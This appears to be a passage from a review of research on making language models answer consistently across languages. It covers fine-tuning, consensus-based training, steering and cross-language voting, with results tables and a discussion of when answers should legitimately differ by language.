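| DCO | 47.6% | 6.4% | 4.1% | 30.9% |
| CM-Align | 49.8% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 36.4% |
| Pooled rewards | 49.4% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 33.0% |
| Qwen-2.5, unchanged | 54.2% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 47.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.1% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 50.5% |
| DCO | 59.4% | 11.8% | 3.0% | 47.1% |
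| CM-Align | 57.1% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 53.3% |
| Pooled rewards | 59.4% | 7.7% | 1.7% | 57.1% |

DCO produced the most agreement in both models, including on wrong answers. In OLMo-2, it nearly tripled the share of facts with the same wrong answer in every language. It did not improve Qwen-2.5's recall without options. The team suspects that DCO mainly moves probability between answers the model can already reach, which helps little when there are no options to choose from.

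Pooled rewards were meant to increase OLMo-2's agreement on these questions but hardly changed it. The main benefit was better recall, which also improved from 13.3% to 19.2% in ten languages outside the training set. The team describes this as narrowing the spread between languages. That is true in relative terms, since Arabic rose from 7.9% to 20.7% while English rose by about a sixth from 62.9%. But English gained about 11 percentage points and Chinese only 5, so the gap between those two grew.

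The team also tested whether showing a model more translated text first helps. They continued pretraining both models on 235 million tokens, mostly from TED talks, with versions of the same passage in several languages placed together. OLMo-2's agreement rose slightly (1.3 points on RankC), and its multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same. Qwen-2.5's agreement fell by 1.2 points and its accuracy by 5.2.

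According to the team, OLMo-2 had seen little text that connected languages, so the translations added new connections, while Qwen-2.5 already had those connections and a burst of unusual text only disrupted them. This is plausible, but the two models differ in many ways besides their mix of languages.

Both models got worse at recalling facts without answer options, OLMo-2 by 7.5 points and Qwen-2.5 by 8.8. OLMo-2 could still pick the right option about as often as before, so it probably hadn't lost the facts. Reading successive passages in different languages may instead have disrupted how it writes an answer.

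### Training on the most common answer

An answer key doesn't exist for questions such as which sport is most popular when no country is given. For these, Resck and colleagues use the model's own most common answer. Their method, C-3PO, works in four steps:

1. Ask the model the same multiple-choice question in eight languages.
2. Take the option that the most languages chose, provided at least two chose it and no other option ties with it.
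3. Build a preference pair for each language, with the common answer as the preferred reply. If the language gave a different answer, that answer is the rejected reply. Otherwise the rejected reply is another option picked at random.
4. Train on all eight versions of the question together.

If the model answers "football" in four languages, "cricket" in two, "baseball" in one and "basketball" in one, it learns to answer "football" in all eight. Before training, Resck and colleagues drop some questions so that the languages whose answers usually win the vote don't dominate.

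The table shows each model before and after training. Consistency is measured with the paper's adapted version of Fleiss' kappa. The next column shows how often a model told to act as someone from a certain country picks that country's answer, and the last shows accuracy on questions about everyday life in the eight countries covered by the training data.

| Model | Consistency | Follows the stated nationality | Cultural knowledge |
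|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.309, 0.405 | 42.4%, 43.2% | 62.7%, 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409, 0.484 | 49.9%, 43.1% | 69.8%, 62.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.581, 0.658 | 58.4%, 55.9% | 72.7%, 71.1% |

Consistency rose in all three models, generally in free-text answers too, although the training used only multiple choice. None of the models improved in cultural knowledge about these countries, and Llama's score fell by nearly 8 points. A variant with a softer consensus recovered most of Llama's losses.

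A vote among languages could also favour the best-documented culture. The common answers leaned towards the United States by up to 4.1 points more than the models' original answers did. The trained models didn't pick up this lean, and no country's share of their answers changed by more than 1.2 points.

### Repairs for conflicting sources

Ki and colleagues tried two ways to correct the preference they had found in WALDO, where models follow whichever article is in the language of the question. The first targets attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They looked for heads that favoured the English article's answer when the question was in English and the other article's answer when it wasn't, then switched off up to eight of these heads while the model was answering.

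The effect was modest. On questions where Llama 3.1 8B had shown the preference, the gap between the two question languages fell from 63.0 points to about 56. Switching off eight random heads lowered the gap to about 60.

The second repair is light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters on a single graphics processor. It makes the original fact more probable in both languages and the altered one less probable. This cut Llama's gap from 63 points to 1.5, a drop of about 98% (the paper's abstract gives 61.5%, which is the drop in points). Llama also became more accurate, giving the original fact 84% of the time when asked in English, up from 16%, and 86% when asked in the other language, up from 79%.

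The articles contained little evidence of which was right. But in the training examples, the article in the other language was always the accurate one, so the model could have learned to trust it over the English one. Repeating the repairs with the roles swapped gave similar results, but if the model was also retrained for that test, it could have learned the opposite rule. A stronger test would mix both arrangements in the same training set. Even a model that scored perfectly on that test would not have learned to point out the disagreement.

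### Steering a model as it answers

Changing a model's parameters may be unnecessary if it already holds both languages' answers. Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions the way it answers German, Spanish or Bulgarian ones. He compared instructing the model to take the perspective of someone from the target culture, lightly fine-tuning it, and steering it. Steering computes the average difference between the model's internal states for the answers preferred in the target language and for those preferred in English, then adds that difference to the model's internal state as it writes.

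All three methods usually brought the answers closer together on facts where the languages had disagreed. In one version of the test, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the English and German answers fell from 0.524 to 0.396 with the instruction, 0.436 with steering and 0.458 with fine-tuning. On a set of everyday cultural choices, the instruction raised the share of answers typical of the target culture from 33% to 86%, while steering and fine-tuning barely changed it.

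Steering also disturbed facts that needed no correction. With one Bulgarian setting, it moved the answers for 182 ordinary subjects away from the target and only 36 towards it. Manev wasn't trying to improve accuracy and didn't measure whether it rose. But his results suggest that some disagreement comes from which answer a model selects rather than from missing knowledge.

### Agreement as a check without an answer key

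If agreement predicted accuracy, users could check a model by asking the same thing in several languages. How well this works depends on whether the languages make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time in each of five languages on questions with two possible answers. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three languages are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{5-k} = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

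If the model always makes the same errors in all five languages, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time, and asking in more than one language does not improve accuracy. The table also includes a middle case, in which the model gives the same answer in all five languages on half of the questions and its errors are independent across languages on the rest.

| Errors | Majority is right | All five agree | Right when all five agree |
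|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 9% | 88% |
| Shared on half of the questions | 64% | 54% | 62% |
| Always shared | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Even partial sharing removes most of the value of a unanimous answer. If a model is right less than half the time, voting across languages makes it less accurate. At 40% accuracy in each language, a majority of five independent answers is right only 32% of the time.

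*PolyFact* tested unchanged versions of Qwen-2.5 and OLMo-2. Qwen-2.5 gave the same answer in all 12 languages for 7.0% of the facts, and about three-quarters of those answers were right. Its accuracy on individual questions was 54% in the larger languages and 42% in the smaller ones, so agreement was a useful sign that an answer was right. OLMo-2's unanimous answers, which covered only about 65 facts, were right 53% of the time, not far above its usual 47%. Still, if errors were independent across languages, 12 matching answers to a four-option question would almost always be right, so the models clearly repeat many mistakes across languages.

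Training a model to agree across languages can make comparing its answers a less useful check for errors. DCO slightly raised the proportion of unanimous answers that were right, because accuracy rose too. But it also increased the number of errors that all 12 languages shared, which such comparisons can't reveal.

Agreement isn't a safe way to choose between models either. *MuBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o was considerably more accurate than two Gemma models on two difficult tests but less consistent across languages.

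Voting has a mixed record. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) had a small Qwen model judge whether proposed answers were correct; half were. They compared its ordinary verdict with a majority vote across languages and with their own method, which shows the model its conflicting verdicts and the reasons it gave for them, then asks it to reconsider, for up to three rounds.

| Test | Ordinary verdict | Vote across languages | Reconsidering one verdict | Reconsidering conflicting verdicts |
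|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Wino-X (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Belebele (reading) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

On two of the tests, voting lowered the judge's accuracy to the level of guessing. Having the judge reconsider when languages disagreed worked better. Part of the benefit came from reconsidering alone, as the fourth column shows, but seeing the conflict between languages helped further on every test. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained 2 to 3 points on the two tests where Fu and Lu tried them.

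Fu and Lu also report that the chance of at least one language being right rises steadily as they add languages, and they take this as evidence that the languages hold complementary information. This is weak evidence when there are only two possible verdicts, because at least one of five random guesses would then be right 97% of the time.

An earlier system, *Rowen* (2024), similarly treated disagreement as a sign that the model was unsure and should look the answer up. This suits facts better than voting because the final answer comes from a source rather than a count of the model's guesses.

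Repeating a question in one language, as in the experiments on founding dates, tests whether a model agrees with itself, which is different from whether it agrees across languages. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, took a majority vote over five attempts. The vote raised a model's agreement with itself by 0.07 to 0.08 and its agreement across languages by only about 0.05. It removed some random variation, but the model didn't retain more of its behaviour when the language changed.

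### When should the answers differ?

Someone who asks in Spanish which number to call in an emergency needs 112 in Spain and 911 in the United States. The right answer depends on where the person is, and the language is a poor guide to that. Similarly, a German tourist driving in Texas who asks in German about turning right at a red light needs the Texas rule. A model trained to give the same number or rule in every language would be wrong for many people, but so would a model that guessed the country from the language. A model could instead ask where the person is, or name the country each answer applies to, and give that same reply in every language.

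On questions about customs, a wrong guess does less harm, and adapting the answer to the language is often helpful. Resck and colleagues therefore recommend training for consistency only when the prompt states the user's identity. They also warn that someone could use the same technique to impose a chosen culture's answers on every language.

Even on a settled fact, a model's most common answer across languages may be wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives 1992 as the founding year of Kreeda Bharti in Hindi, but gives 1986 in three other languages and a different year in each of the remaining four. Training it to give the most common answer would replace the correct Hindi answer with 1986. Training it to match its English answer would do the same if that answer were 1986.

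Blending probabilities preserves the Hindi answer only if the model is confident in it. If the model gives 1992 a probability of 60% in Hindi but 10% in English, with the rest on 1986, DCO with equal strengths would give 1986 a probability of 86% in both languages. Facts known mainly to one community are most at risk, and they are also the facts that most need to be transferred to other languages. Training on such facts should therefore start from a source, or at least give more weight to the language in which the fact is documented.

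The case for giving the same answer in every language is strongest where people rely on a model for information. A Swahili speaker is as entitled to a correct medical fact as an English speaker. When answers on disputed questions vary by language, each side can be left with only its own account and no sign that another exists. A common answer could still describe the dispute without averaging the two sides' positions.

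The case for local variation is strongest on values, where a consensus among languages reflects the answers that the model's training made most common, rather than a consensus among people. To test how models negotiate on behalf of cultures, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, trained a separate model on survey answers from each of eight countries, then had pairs of models discuss 457 contentious topics. In ordinary debates between the American and Thai models, the outcomes drifted towards the values of English-speaking countries.

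Their alternative rewards each side both for keeping its core principles and for making proposals the other can accept. With this method, the models kept 56% of their original value positions on average, compared with 50% after a debate. The gain is small, and the models represent national opinion rather than individual people, but the drift in the debates is a reason to distrust agreement that no one has checked for fairness.

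Liu and colleagues, whose method produced some of the largest gains in consistency, caution that enforcing it too strictly could erase legitimate differences between cultures. But not all differences in a model's answers reflect cultural ones. Wedgwood and colleagues found that switching languages changed answers about values without bringing them closer to what speakers of the language believe, so preserving those changes would do little to represent local opinion.

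When asked whether someone should move home to care for a frail parent, for example, a model could describe the range of views the same way in every language. But someone facing that decision may want advice rather than a survey of opinion. Two people who both ask in Korean can reasonably get different advice, while one person who asks in Korean and again in English can reasonably get the same advice both times.
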